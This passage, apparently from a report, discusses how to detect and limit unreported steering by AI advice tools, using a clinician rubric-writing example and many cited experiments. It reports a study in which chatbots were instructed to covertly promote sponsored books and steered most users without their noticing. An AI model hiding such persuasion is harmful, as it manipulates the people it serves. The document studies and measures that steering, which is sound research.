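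Surveys can also miss steering. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people moved their rankings closer to an AI's when it tied its argument to their own circumstances. Their general ratings of the AI stayed much the same, but they reported feeling more influenced when asked directly. Direct questions can miss influence too. In the autocomplete experiments, most participants denied being influenced when asked, even though their opinions had shifted.

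To detect unreported steering, the company has to compare what people wrote with what they would have written under different advice, or none. Nobody can observe both for the same criterion at the same time, so each method below uses a substitute for what people would have written, and goes wrong where that substitute is poor.

### Withholding advice at random

A holdout is a randomly chosen share of people or items that gets no advice, like the ICLR reviews that the organisers left without feedback. The measure is a simple difference:

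average effect = share of criteria with some feature when the tool advises − share with that feature when it does not.

The comparison has to include every criterion in the advised group, whether or not the clinician accepted the suggestion. That way it also captures the influence of suggestions she rejected.

Suppose the company wants to know whether the tool makes criteria more cautious, for instance by awarding more points for telling patients to see a doctor. Without the tool, 20 per cent of criteria reward caution, and with it 25 per cent do. A clinician who writes twenty criteria would write five cautious ones instead of four, and neither she nor a colleague is likely to notice the difference.

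A trial needs many criteria to detect such a difference. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the tool has no effect, and requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Those two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the size of each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090 criteria.

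This assumes that every criterion is independent of the others, but a cautious clinician writes cautiously again and again. If each clinician writes 20 criteria, and two criteria by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the trial must be larger by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

Each group then needs about 2,125 criteria, which means about 107 clinicians per group. The company has forty clinicians in all.

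| Trial | Criteria per group | Chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clinicians with the tool, 20 without, 20 criteria each | 400 | 23% |
| The same clinicians, 100 criteria each | 2,000 | 34% |
| 107 clinicians with the tool, 107 without, 20 criteria each | 2,140 | 80% |
| 40 clinicians, 55 criteria each, tool switched off for a random half of each person's criteria | 1,100 | just over 80% |

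The smallest trial would miss the effect more than three times in four. If it measured exactly the true difference of 5 points, the margin of error would run from about −3 to +13, and a careless writer would report that the tool had no significant effect. A significant result would require a measured difference of at least 8 points, which would exaggerate the effect. The trial could reliably detect only a much larger change, from 20 to about 32 per cent. Even with an unlimited number of criteria from each clinician, the chance of detection would rise only to about 40 per cent, because the trial would still be comparing only 20 people with 20 others.

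The last design in the table works better because it compares each clinician with herself. Its weakness is that she still remembers the tool's advice when it is switched off. If she has learned to write more cautiously, she will also do so on the criteria without advice, and the difference between advised and unadvised criteria will shrink.

Withholding advice on some items may also change how people treat advice on the rest. In the experiment by Noti and Chen, people accepted an algorithm's estimate more than twice as often when it appeared only in some cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tests this more directly. One group gets correct advice on all eight tasks, while the other sees "No advice available" on two randomly selected tasks in the middle. A company could likewise add a group that always gets advice. If that group's criteria differ from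 the advised criteria in the main trial, switching the advice on and off has itself had an effect.

Withholding the advice from some workers entirely avoids most of these problems, and it is feasible in a working service. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities to use patient records with or without built-in AI advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the advised group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for the officer and the facility, the estimate favoured the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers rated the advised officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better. The trial therefore found a change in the work but could not establish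 one in the outcomes for patients, most of whom recover anyway. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Studies of steering should therefore measure the work itself first, because a change in the work may affect final outcomes too little or too slowly to be detected there.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If the tool makes half the clinicians more cautious and the other half less so, comparing them with the holdout group may show no average difference.

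### Changing the advice instead of removing it

A company that can't switch its tool off can still vary what it suggests. The test needs two suggestions that are equally defensible, such as "The answer tells the patient to see a doctor within two days" and "The answer lists the symptoms that should send the patient to a doctor". The tool picks one at random, and the company calculates

advice sensitivity = share who produce A when advised A − share who produce A when advised B.

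If 70 per cent of clinicians write the first version when the tool suggests it, and 30 per cent write the first version when the tool suggests the second, the sensitivity is the difference, 0.4. Better advice can't explain this difference, because neither suggestion is better. In a holdout, though, a change may mean only that the tool was right.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, applied the same logic to pensions. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a small bonus that depended on how the portfolio performed in a simulation. Each participant then saw one of two AI-written portfolios, an aggressive one or a conservative one, and could revise their own. To compare whole portfolios, the researchers placed each one on a line between the two recommendations:

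position of *p* = (*A* − *C*) · (*p* − *C*) ÷ ‖*A* − *C*‖².

Here *p*, *A* and *C* list the percentages in each product for the person's portfolio, the aggressive portfolio and the conservative portfolio, respectively. The dot means multiplying the two lists product by product and adding the results, and the double bars mean the length of the difference. The conservative portfolio has position 0 and the aggressive one position 1. People advised to be aggressive ended up 0.37 further along the line than people advised to be conservative (margin of error 0.30 to 0.43), so more than a third of the difference between the recommendations showed up in people's choices. A short written rationale made no detectable difference to that share.

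This method misses any influence that the two suggestions share. Both AI portfolios spread the money over at least seven products, so a push towards spreading it would not show up in the 0.37. If both versions of a medical criterion name particular drugs, comparing them cannot show whether the tool has made clinicians stop writing general duties. A company that suspects a shared influence of this kind needs to compare two suggestions that differ in exactly that respect.

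High sensitivity is also harmless when people have no preference between the options. A clinician who sees no difference between two wordings may as well use the one the system suggests.

The strongest recent demonstration is a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they instructed the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2 per cent of participants chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used a search page that listed sponsored books near the top. With the chatbot, a sponsored book was therefore about six times as likely to be chosen as an unsponsored one, yet only 22.3 per cent of the participants who used it reported any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed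 to hide the promotion, fewer participants chose a sponsored book (40.7 per cent), but only 14.6 per cent reported bias.

The researchers told the chatbots to persuade, so these figures don't describe an ordinary assistant. They do show that a random test can find steering that most of the people steered can't report. Without the random marking, nobody could have said whether people chose a book because the chatbot promoted it or because they wanted it anyway.

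### A first answer before the advice

Randomising groups gives averages. To measure how far advice moves a particular person, researchers usually ask her to answer first, show her the advice and let her answer again. The standard measure is

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

Suppose a clinician makes a criterion worth 60 points, the tool advises 80, and she changes it to 70. She has moved 10 of the 20 points advised, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it in full.

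According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies of this kind typically find a mean of about 0.3, but the mean can mislead. If three clinicians in ten adopt the advice completely and the other seven ignore it, the mean is 0.3, the same as if all ten had moved three tenths of the way toward the advice. The company would draw quite different conclusions from these two cases, so it should look at the individual values.

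The formula is also undefined when the first answer already equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. A clinician who starts at 79, sees advice of 80 and settles on 75 has a weight of −4. In one of the studies reported in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 0.67 per cent of values were undefined and 2.67 per cent fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The researchers dropped the undefined values and moved the others to the nearer end of the range. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) compared rules for handling such values in a forecasting game with 69 players. The average weight stayed between 0.38 and 0.45 for every source of advice under every rule.

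A more serious problem is that people sometimes change their minds when they look again. Liu and Sinchaisri point out that a change within a round does not show the effect of advice compared with no advice. The company could let a random group reconsider their points without seeing a suggestion, then compare the size and direction of their changes with those of people who saw one.

Asking for a first answer also changes the situation it is meant to measure. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* explains that people tend to stay close to their own initial estimate. Someone who has committed to 60 may therefore resist advice she would have accepted if she had seen it first. If the tool normally fills in the points before she starts, this test will probably understate its everyday influence. After a year of use, her unaided 60 may also already reflect the tool. Glickman and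 Sharot found this kind of influence in first answers, and a weight of advice does not measure it.

### Planted mistakes

The most direct way to find out whether people would refuse bad advice is to give them some. The company inserts a few suggestions that it knows to be wrong and compares

discrimination = share of sound suggestions accepted − share of planted errors accepted.

This measure would have distinguished between the two clinicians who both accepted 95 per cent of the tool's suggestions until it went wrong. The one who rejected nine of the ten bad suggestions would score 0.85, and the one who accepted all ten would score −0.05.

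A handful of planted errors is too few to assess one person reliably. Someone who would accept a quarter of all bad suggestions has about a 6 per cent chance of rejecting ten in a row. The errors must also resemble those the tool makes. A clinician who catches a suggestion to double the ibuprofen may still accept one that leaves out naproxen. If each suggestion is sound but the tool favours one kind of treatment overall, she has no error to catch. People who suspect a test will also check more carefully than usual.

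How far people follow planted advice depends partly on whether it fits what they already believe. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose character traits for strangers from photographs of their faces, first alone and then with what they believed were an AI's recommendations. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Those that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias, but carried over into people's choices less well. A test whose planted errors all contradicted people's existing beliefs would therefore make them look more independent than they are.

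Allan and colleagues used controlled experiments because, they explain, researchers can't ethically release biased systems where they affect real decisions. The same objection applies to a medical rubric. If a clinician accepts a deliberately bad suggestion, the error could be used to train a model that advises patients. The company would have to run the test on old questions whose criteria are no longer used, and have a second person confirm that every planted error has been removed. It should also tell the clinicians in advance that some suggestions may be deliberate mistakes, even if that makes them more alert, and show them afterwards which ones were. Misleading staff about their tools without their agreement would give them good reason to distrust sound advice too.

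### Taking the tool away

If a tool only supplies answers, its influence should end when the answers stop. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants saw squares of dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples, and had to say which colour was more common. A fictitious AI labelled each sample for some participants. It was always wrong on samples with 40 per cent dark cells and right on all others. The table shows how often participants made the same mistake.

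| Group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

After the advice stopped, the errors persisted and spread to samples the AI had never labelled. In the second experiment, both groups judged five new samples that were exactly half dark and half light. People who had used the AI put an average of 2.9 of the five in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.2 for the others.

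In the second experiment, 58 per cent of the assisted group said they had detected errors in the AI's advice, as did 80.7 per cent of participants in the third. Knowing that a tool is sometimes wrong evidently doesn't protect people from repeating its mistakes. People who had done the task well on their own also made as many errors as the others once they had the AI's advice.

The third experiment also shows that switching off a tool can fail to reveal its influence. A company that did this and compared the same people before and after would have seen errors fall from 37 to 33 per cent, a change too small to be statistically significant. It might have concluded that the tool had little influence, when the influence was large and continued after the tool was gone. A withdrawal test needs a comparison group that never used the tool, or records from before it was introduced.

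These were short online sessions with a made-up disease, and the second phase followed the first directly. The errors may fade within days, and a doctor with years of training has other knowledge to fall back on. Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors. People may need time to start looking carefully again, in which case the problem would correct itself, or they may have learned a wrong rule from the AI, which might persist. Testing the same people a week and a month later would help to separate the two.

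### When everyone's work becomes more alike

To measure a loss of variety across the forty clinicians, the company could sort criteria by the concern they raise and calculate the chance that two criteria, picked at random, raise the same one. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of the different concerns,

chance of a match = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

Suppose that without the tool 40 per cent of criteria are about drug interactions, 30 per cent about dose, 20 per cent about warning signs and 10 per cent about the patient's other illnesses. The chance that two randomly chosen criteria are about the same topic is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the shares with the tool are 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent, that chance rises to 0.54, and no criteria cover the patient's other illnesses. For ratings and other numbers, a fall in the standard deviation shows the same narrowing.

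In the British writing study by Röttger and colleagues, writers differed less in how confident they seemed to readers when they had AI assistance, with the standard deviation falling from 24.1 to 20.5 points. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed among the least confident gained 18.3 points, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6.

This pattern could be good or bad. Many people want such a tool to help weak writers catch up, and correct answers are more alike than mistakes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that using AI made people's choices converge and, in tasks with an objective answer, made them more accurate. Convergence is more worrying where there is no single right answer, or where the lost variety included the rare observation that would have caught an error, so the company should read the criteria that disappeared. The measure also misses a shift that an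 average would show, because the spread stays the same if the tool makes every clinician more cautious by the same amount.

### Comparing reported with measured influence

Self-reports become more useful once there is something to check them against. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four Amazon products. For each, participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and then the other. They rated the product at every stage. The researchers calculated

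directional influence = (rating after a source − rating before it) × (+1 if the source was positive, −1 if it was negative).

So a fall in the rating after a negative summary counts as influence, as does a rise after a positive one. The AI summary influenced ratings more than the reviews did in about 27 to 28 per cent of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6 per cent. Summaries had much more influence when people read them first, while reviews had about the same influence in either position.

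Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimated the summaries' influence. That is plausible, but participants ranked the sources by helpfulness, and a source can change someone's mind without seeming helpful. The researchers also edited the summaries to be entirely positive or entirely negative, which real summaries seldom are.

The clinicians' company could ask a plainer question: "How many of your last hundred criteria would have been different without the tool?" If the average answer is one, but a holdout shows that the tool raises the share of cautious criteria from 20 to 25 per cent, then at least five in a hundred have changed and the clinicians are missing most of the effect. This comparison works for the group but can't identify which clinicians misjudge themselves, because a holdout doesn't show which criteria changed or whose they were. Replaying a writing session and asking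 about each pause, as Bhat and colleagues did, is more informative about individuals but too slow to use with everyone.

### Running a test on a live tool

Most of these methods assume a group that the tool has not influenced, which can be hard to find a year after launch. Clinicians in the holdout may have used the tool before, or picked up its tendencies from colleagues who still use it. Suppose this has already raised their share of cautious criteria from 20 to 23 per cent, while the advised group is at 25. The trial then measures an effect of 2 percentage points instead of 5, and needs about 7,150 independent criteria per group to detect it instead of 1,090.

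The Kenyan trial had this problem even though its organisers had planned for it. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases, some patients saw officers from both groups, and a software error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues note that any remaining leakage would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it should. The best precaution is to collect unaided work before launch. Failing that, a company can recruit new clinicians who have never seen the tool, or randomise whole clinics or teams so that close colleagues are in the same group.

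The company also has to decide who should run the test. A tool's owner has reasons to find that the tool helps and does not steer, and can get that result without falsifying anything, for instance by running a trial with only forty people and reporting no significant effect. An outside tester should choose the outcome and the sample size before seeing the data. She also needs more than a public version of the tool, because, as Salvi and colleagues observe, conversational systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. For the clinicians' tool, the logs would have to include the suggestions that people rejected and the order in which they appeared, because a list of accepted wordings would not reveal a bias in what the tool offered. The tester must also be able to withhold and swap suggestions, which normally only the owner can do. Her independence therefore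 depends partly on a contract that grants this access and the right to publish an unwelcome result.

### Whether a measured effect is a harm

None of these numbers shows that the tool has done anything wrong. A rise in cautious criteria from 20 to 25 per cent might protect patients from dangerous drugs, or it might produce a model that sends people with ordinary backache to hospital. To tell which, the company needs a standard for comparison, and the obvious choices can lead to different conclusions.

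*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from a language model at two clinics in Nigeria. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from the model and could revise the plan. The plans were only for the study, and a physician then examined and treated every patient. The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54 per cent of cases and said in 95 per cent that the model had helped them provide better care. But when the physicians compared the two plans for the patients they had seen, without being told which was which, they found little or no improvement.

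Academic doctors who reviewed the written records of 59 selected patients found at least one error in 63 per cent of the original plans, and judged that the revisions reduced that share by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the physicians on site saw a reduction of less than 4 points, which could have been chance. Abaluck and colleagues can't say for certain who was right, because the academics had more training and the physicians on site had met the patients. An earlier, non-randomised comparison would not have revealed this disagreement if it had relied on the health workers' opinions.

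Ratings of paperwork seem especially likely to overstate how well these tools work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of the tool in the Kenyan trial, reported 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, and every clinician surveyed said the tool had improved care. The later trial again found better records but no clear effect on patients. The two results are compatible, since most patients recover despite minor errors, but a company that relied only on the first would have overestimated its tool.

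For steering, the reference should be what the person herself would choose if she were informed and unhurried. The company can then ask whether the advice moved her towards that choice:

movement = distance between unadvised work and informed choice − distance between advised work and informed choice.

A positive result means the tool brought her closer to what informed clinicians would choose. If they would make 30 per cent of their criteria reward caution, the tool has reduced her distance from 10 points to 5. If they would choose 20 per cent, it has moved her 5 points away. If they would choose 22 per cent, it has moved her in the right direction but too far, leaving her 3 points away instead of 2.

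The company could estimate the informed choice by showing clinicians the unaided and advised versions of a criterion for each question in a random sample, without saying which is which. It should also show them which answers the grader would pass under each version. The clinicians should have as much time as they want and be paid the same whichever version they pick. Some of them should never have used the tool, because those who have may prefer its style only out of habit. If the two groups disagree, that would suggest the tool has changed what its users want, but not that the change is bad.

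The book experiment included a simple version of this test. Participants could keep the e-book they had chosen or take a dollar instead, and they made that choice again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points, which could have been chance, in the group that used the search page. Salvi and colleagues call the declines modest, since most people who had kept their book still did. But only 30 to 39 per cent had initially kept it, so roughly one in seven of them changed their mind. Those who still kept their book did not necessarily endorse what had happened, because they could exchange it only for the dollar and not for a different book.

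## Designing advice that people can refuse

If a test shows that the rubric tool moves the forty clinicians away from what they would write with enough time and information, warning them will probably not help, since warnings made no difference in the autocomplete experiments. The company can instead change what the tool comments on, when it comments, what clinicians lose by refusing, and what happens to refused work. All of these changes have drawbacks, and researchers have tested some of them much less than others.

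### Comments on form only

A tool that proposes no content cannot push content in one direction. It could flag the criterion "The answer takes his kidneys into account" as hard to mark yes or no, without suggesting a replacement. The clinician would then supply any drug names.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) contains rules of this kind for a language model that drafts medical criteria. A grader must be able to answer each criterion with yes or no, independently of the others. A criterion should also give the actual value of a test result instead of checking whether the answer mentions it. These rules don't determine what a criterion is about, but another rule does. For safety-critical decisions, one criterion must check that the answer makes no dangerous recommendation. That is a good rule, but a tool limited to advice on form could not suggest such a criterion, so a clinician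 who had forgotten about dangerous painkillers would get no reminder.

Rewording also tends to change more than form. In the British writing study, the AI changed readers' impressions of the writers even when its only task was to improve a finished paragraph. A tool meant to leave substance alone should therefore describe the problem and let the writer choose the new wording, although this takes longer than pressing "accept".

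### Thinking before the advice appears

Designers can also keep people from accepting advice too quickly by using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

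The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped, but people who had no AI did much better. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs than when they saw the suggestion at once, so a company that tracked only average accuracy would see no reason to use them. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports slowing people down more than it supports having them answer first in particular.

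Later tests are less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks for which an AI had produced a plan and a draft, some with planted errors. One prompt asked participants what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan, and another asked what would happen if a key step failed. People missed fewer errors with the question about assumptions than with the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions, but the evidence for it is weak. After adjusting for the task and the participants' characteristics, they found that people who answered it were less likely to give accurate feedback than people without a prompt. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three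 forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Answering first also leaves a record of what the person thought. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, their June 2026 guidelines for officials and politicians, Helming and Marsh give the example of an official preparing a brief on traffic congestion. Before opening a chatbot, he lists the groups affected and the trade-offs between them, and sends the list to his manager. She can later see what changed and ask whether the chatbot was the reason.

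Advice still influences people who record their own judgment before seeing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own assessment first, but their final assessments moved about halfway towards the AI's. This happened whether the advice would have improved their answer or made it worse, and time pressure strengthened the effect.

First answers can also drift towards the advice over time. In the bail experiment by Noti and Chen, people who never saw the algorithm's estimates put a defendant's risk at zero in 10.5 per cent of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who saw its estimate after every answer learned to almost never predict zero either. Those who saw it only when it was likely to help still predicted zero in 11.0 per cent of cases. Letting people answer first therefore seems to work better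 if the tool then withholds its advice most of the time, though it will sometimes withhold advice that would have helped.

### An assistant presented as having values

Writers might also rely less on an assistant if they thought it had opinions of its own. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues tested this in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026). They had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts with autocomplete. Some first saw charts of how "the AI" had answered 15 questions from an international values survey, such as how important family, work and religion were to it.

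The AI's share of the final text was on average 20 per cent lower in the three groups that saw the charts than in the group that did not. Only one of the three differences was statistically significant. In that group, which saw the AI's values without first answering the survey, the AI's share was 23.8 per cent, compared with 36.4 per cent in the group that saw no charts. Charts that compared the AI's values with the writer's own did not reduce the share further, though the researchers had expected them to.

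The result is promising, but it is compatible with the finding that warnings failed. Gao and colleagues measured how much of the AI's text people kept, not whether their opinions changed. In the autocomplete experiments, opinions shifted even among people who accepted no text. Most of the suggestions were also neutral on the values in the charts. The charts may only have encouraged people to write more themselves, which would still be useful if the aim is to keep people's writing from becoming alike.

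### Refusing as easily as accepting

When refusing advice costs people something, they follow it more often, as *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) shows with an economic model.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how 2,784 people responded when rejecting an AI's answer took slightly more work than accepting it. Participants saw tables from company reports and a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked the AI's as incorrect. That group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors.

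They also rejected fewer figures that were correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, although this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. When advice is easy to refuse, therefore, people also refuse good advice more often. Whether easy refusal is worthwhile depends on which mistake does more harm. In a medical rubric, one missed danger could easily do more harm than several needless refusals.

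Accepting and refusing advice can be equally easy without being effortless. RealPage's managers had to explain their refusals but not their acceptances. A company that wants considered decisions could ask for a short reason in both cases, though this would slow everyone down.

Making advice as easy to reject as to accept does little for someone who cannot recognise the error. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to detect.

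People also care about how their choices look to others. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), this concern made participants follow an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85 per cent accurate, but replaced some with their own answers, which were right only about 25 per cent of the time. Managers should therefore not see how often each clinician accepts or refuses advice.

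This is hard to reconcile with keeping a record. Helming and Marsh want a named person to check what the user accepted from a chatbot and what she challenged, because otherwise nobody can tell whether she reviewed the output or just approved it. The company could give that record to a colleague who reviews the content and has no say over her pay or future work.

### A person to read what the check rejects

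Letting people refuse advice easily does little good if an automated check then rejects their work. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a check used on clinicians' rubrics. Canvas Medical, which makes an AI system that drafts notes from medical consultations, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for judging the notes. For each consultation, a clinician compared three to five notes, chose the best and the worst, and wrote criteria. The clinician could start with an empty rubric or one already filled in from the case, and had the final say over its content.

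A language model then used her rubric to score both notes three times. The rubric passed only if

highest score of the worst note < lowest score of the best note.

If the best note scored 80, 84 and 82 and the worst scored 60, 79 and 70, the rubric passed, because the worst note's highest score, 79, was below the best note's lowest, 80. The rubric would have failed if the worst note had reached 81 even once.

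This check is better than one that compares criteria with a house style, because it tests whether the rubric reproduces its author's judgement. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed. Many of the others may have been badly written, and some were probably early attempts, but clinicians also had trouble when two notes were almost equally good, which one of them called "a distinction without meaningful difference". They found treatment plans, patients' emotions and who had said what hardest to turn into criteria. A check that discards every rubric that fails could therefore remove the concerns that the model scores badly.

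A person reading a failed rubric could tell whether the problem was the wording, the scorer or two nearly identical notes. If each took five minutes, reading all 2,737 failures would take about 230 hours, on top of the 919 hours the clinicians spent on the project. It would be quicker to read every rubric whose author objects and a random sample of the rest. The reader should form a view before seeing the automatic score, or she may repeat it.

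### Changing the system before the people

Before asking a clinician to change her wording, the company should use answers that people have already graded to test whether the grader can apply it as written. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared an automatic grader's verdicts with a sample of 6,200 of the 60,896 grades that physicians gave to chatbot answers in HealthBench, a public test of medical chatbots. It averaged the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that a grader could not do well by marking nearly everything as met.

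If the grader often disagrees with physicians about loosely worded criteria, the company can try a stronger model or clearer instructions. Changing the system worked in hiring, where showing evaluators the CV greatly reduced how much they favored one writing tool over another.

The notes in the project by Shah and colleagues also improved without any change in the clinicians' work. On the same rubrics, the median score stayed at about 84 per cent while the developers tried four versions of their system with different instructions and data handling. It rose to about 95 per cent when they switched to newer models.

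Replacing a grader means that old and new scores are no longer comparable, and someone has to repeat the comparison with human grades. Even a better grader cannot supply what the clinician left out.

### Less extreme drafts that fewer writers wanted

After their warnings to writers had failed, Röttger and colleagues tried changing the assistant so that it would not make people's political opinions seem more extreme. In this third study, 769 new writers followed the same procedure as in the main study, except that the AI always worked from their bullet points. One of each writer's three AI paragraphs came from the ordinary assistant, one from an assistant with an extra instruction, and one from a system that chose among several drafts. Another 2,543 people rated the texts.

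The 113-word instruction told the model that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should not distort the writer's stance. It had no clear effect. The ordinary assistant made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the instructed one made them seem 6.2 points more extreme, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

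To choose among drafts, the researchers trained two reward models on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place the author of an AI draft on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other used the bullet points to predict where readers would place the writer if they read her own paragraph. The assistant wrote ten drafts, and the system picked the one with the lowest penalty:

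penalty = *w* × |draft's distance from 50 − writer's distance from 50|.

The weight *w* was 0.688 if the draft was more extreme than the writer's own text and 0.448 if it was more moderate, because more writers had objected to seeming too extreme than too moderate. Suppose a writer's bullet points put her at 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A draft at 78 is 8 points too extreme, so its penalty is 0.688 × 8 = 5.5. A draft at 61 is 9 points too moderate, so its penalty is 0.448 × 9 = 4.0. The system would choose the draft at 61, although it is slightly further from her position.

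Selection reduced the distortion by 54.6 per cent, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of cases in which writers strictly preferred the AI's paragraph to their own also fell, from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent.

This is likely because readers do not judge these qualities separately. Across the studies, writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). Choosing less extreme drafts therefore reduced the AI's boost to how confident and clear writers seemed by about 27 per cent each, and its boost to how knowledgeable they seemed by about 17 per cent. Writers liked those boosts, but a person who wants to sound surer of her opinion without sounding more extreme will rarely come across that way to readers.

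The predictions were also rough, missing readers' average ratings on test data by about 6 points for AI paragraphs and 9 points for bullet points. The system could therefore reduce the average distortion a good deal and still misjudge many individual writers.

Distortion can even benefit the writer. In another of their experiments, readers had 20 pence and could give any part of it to a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times that amount and might return some. Readers gave writers who had used AI 2.5 pence more than those who had written alone when the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, compared with a difference of 0.6 pence when it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build less distorting assistants unless someone finds a way around the trade-off.

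### What to reward, and what to compare it with

A company that judged those writing assistants by how often people accepted their suggestions would choose the ordinary one and bring back most of the distortion. It needs a measure that doesn't rise just because people accept more suggestions. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) sets such a goal for recommendation systems. Since people will ignore some recommendations, the goal is to choose those that lead to the best results from the person and the system together, rather than to increase compliance.

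Noti and Chen used a similar method to train the model that decided when to show advice. In its training examples, showing advice was the right choice whenever the algorithm's estimate had been more accurate than the person's, so the training did not reward persuasiveness. They could do this because they knew which defendants later broke the terms of their release. Nobody has a comparable record of correct answers for a rubric. The closest substitute is the judgement of clinicians who have not seen the tool's suggestions, so the company needs to keep a set of unassisted work.

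*RubricRAG* (2026) shows why that work has to stay unassisted. It trains a model to write medical rubrics, partly by rewarding it for resembling rubrics that people wrote. If those people had used an earlier version of the model to write them, training would reward the new version for resembling the old one. The project by Shah and colleagues may have a milder form of this problem, because its clinicians could start from a pre-filled rubric.

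Unassisted work is expensive. Shah and colleagues put the cost of a rubric at about 29.50 dollars from a clinician and 2 cents from a language model. In their later experiments, the model's rubrics also agreed with an individual clinician's on how to rank notes about as closely as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. A company would still have reason to pay clinicians, because the clinicians' rubrics had also come to agree less with each other as the notes improved and became harder to rank. And as Shah and colleagues point out, two rubrics can rank notes identically while emphasising different medical concerns. A reference set of 200 clinician rubrics would cost about 5,900 dollars at that price, and the company would have to renew it as medicine and its own questions changed.

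### When advice should become an open rule

Some conformity is unavoidable. If the grader can only handle yes-or-no criteria, any other kind will fail, even if the tool has a "dismiss" button. The company then effectively requires yes-or-no criteria, whether or not it has told the clinicians.

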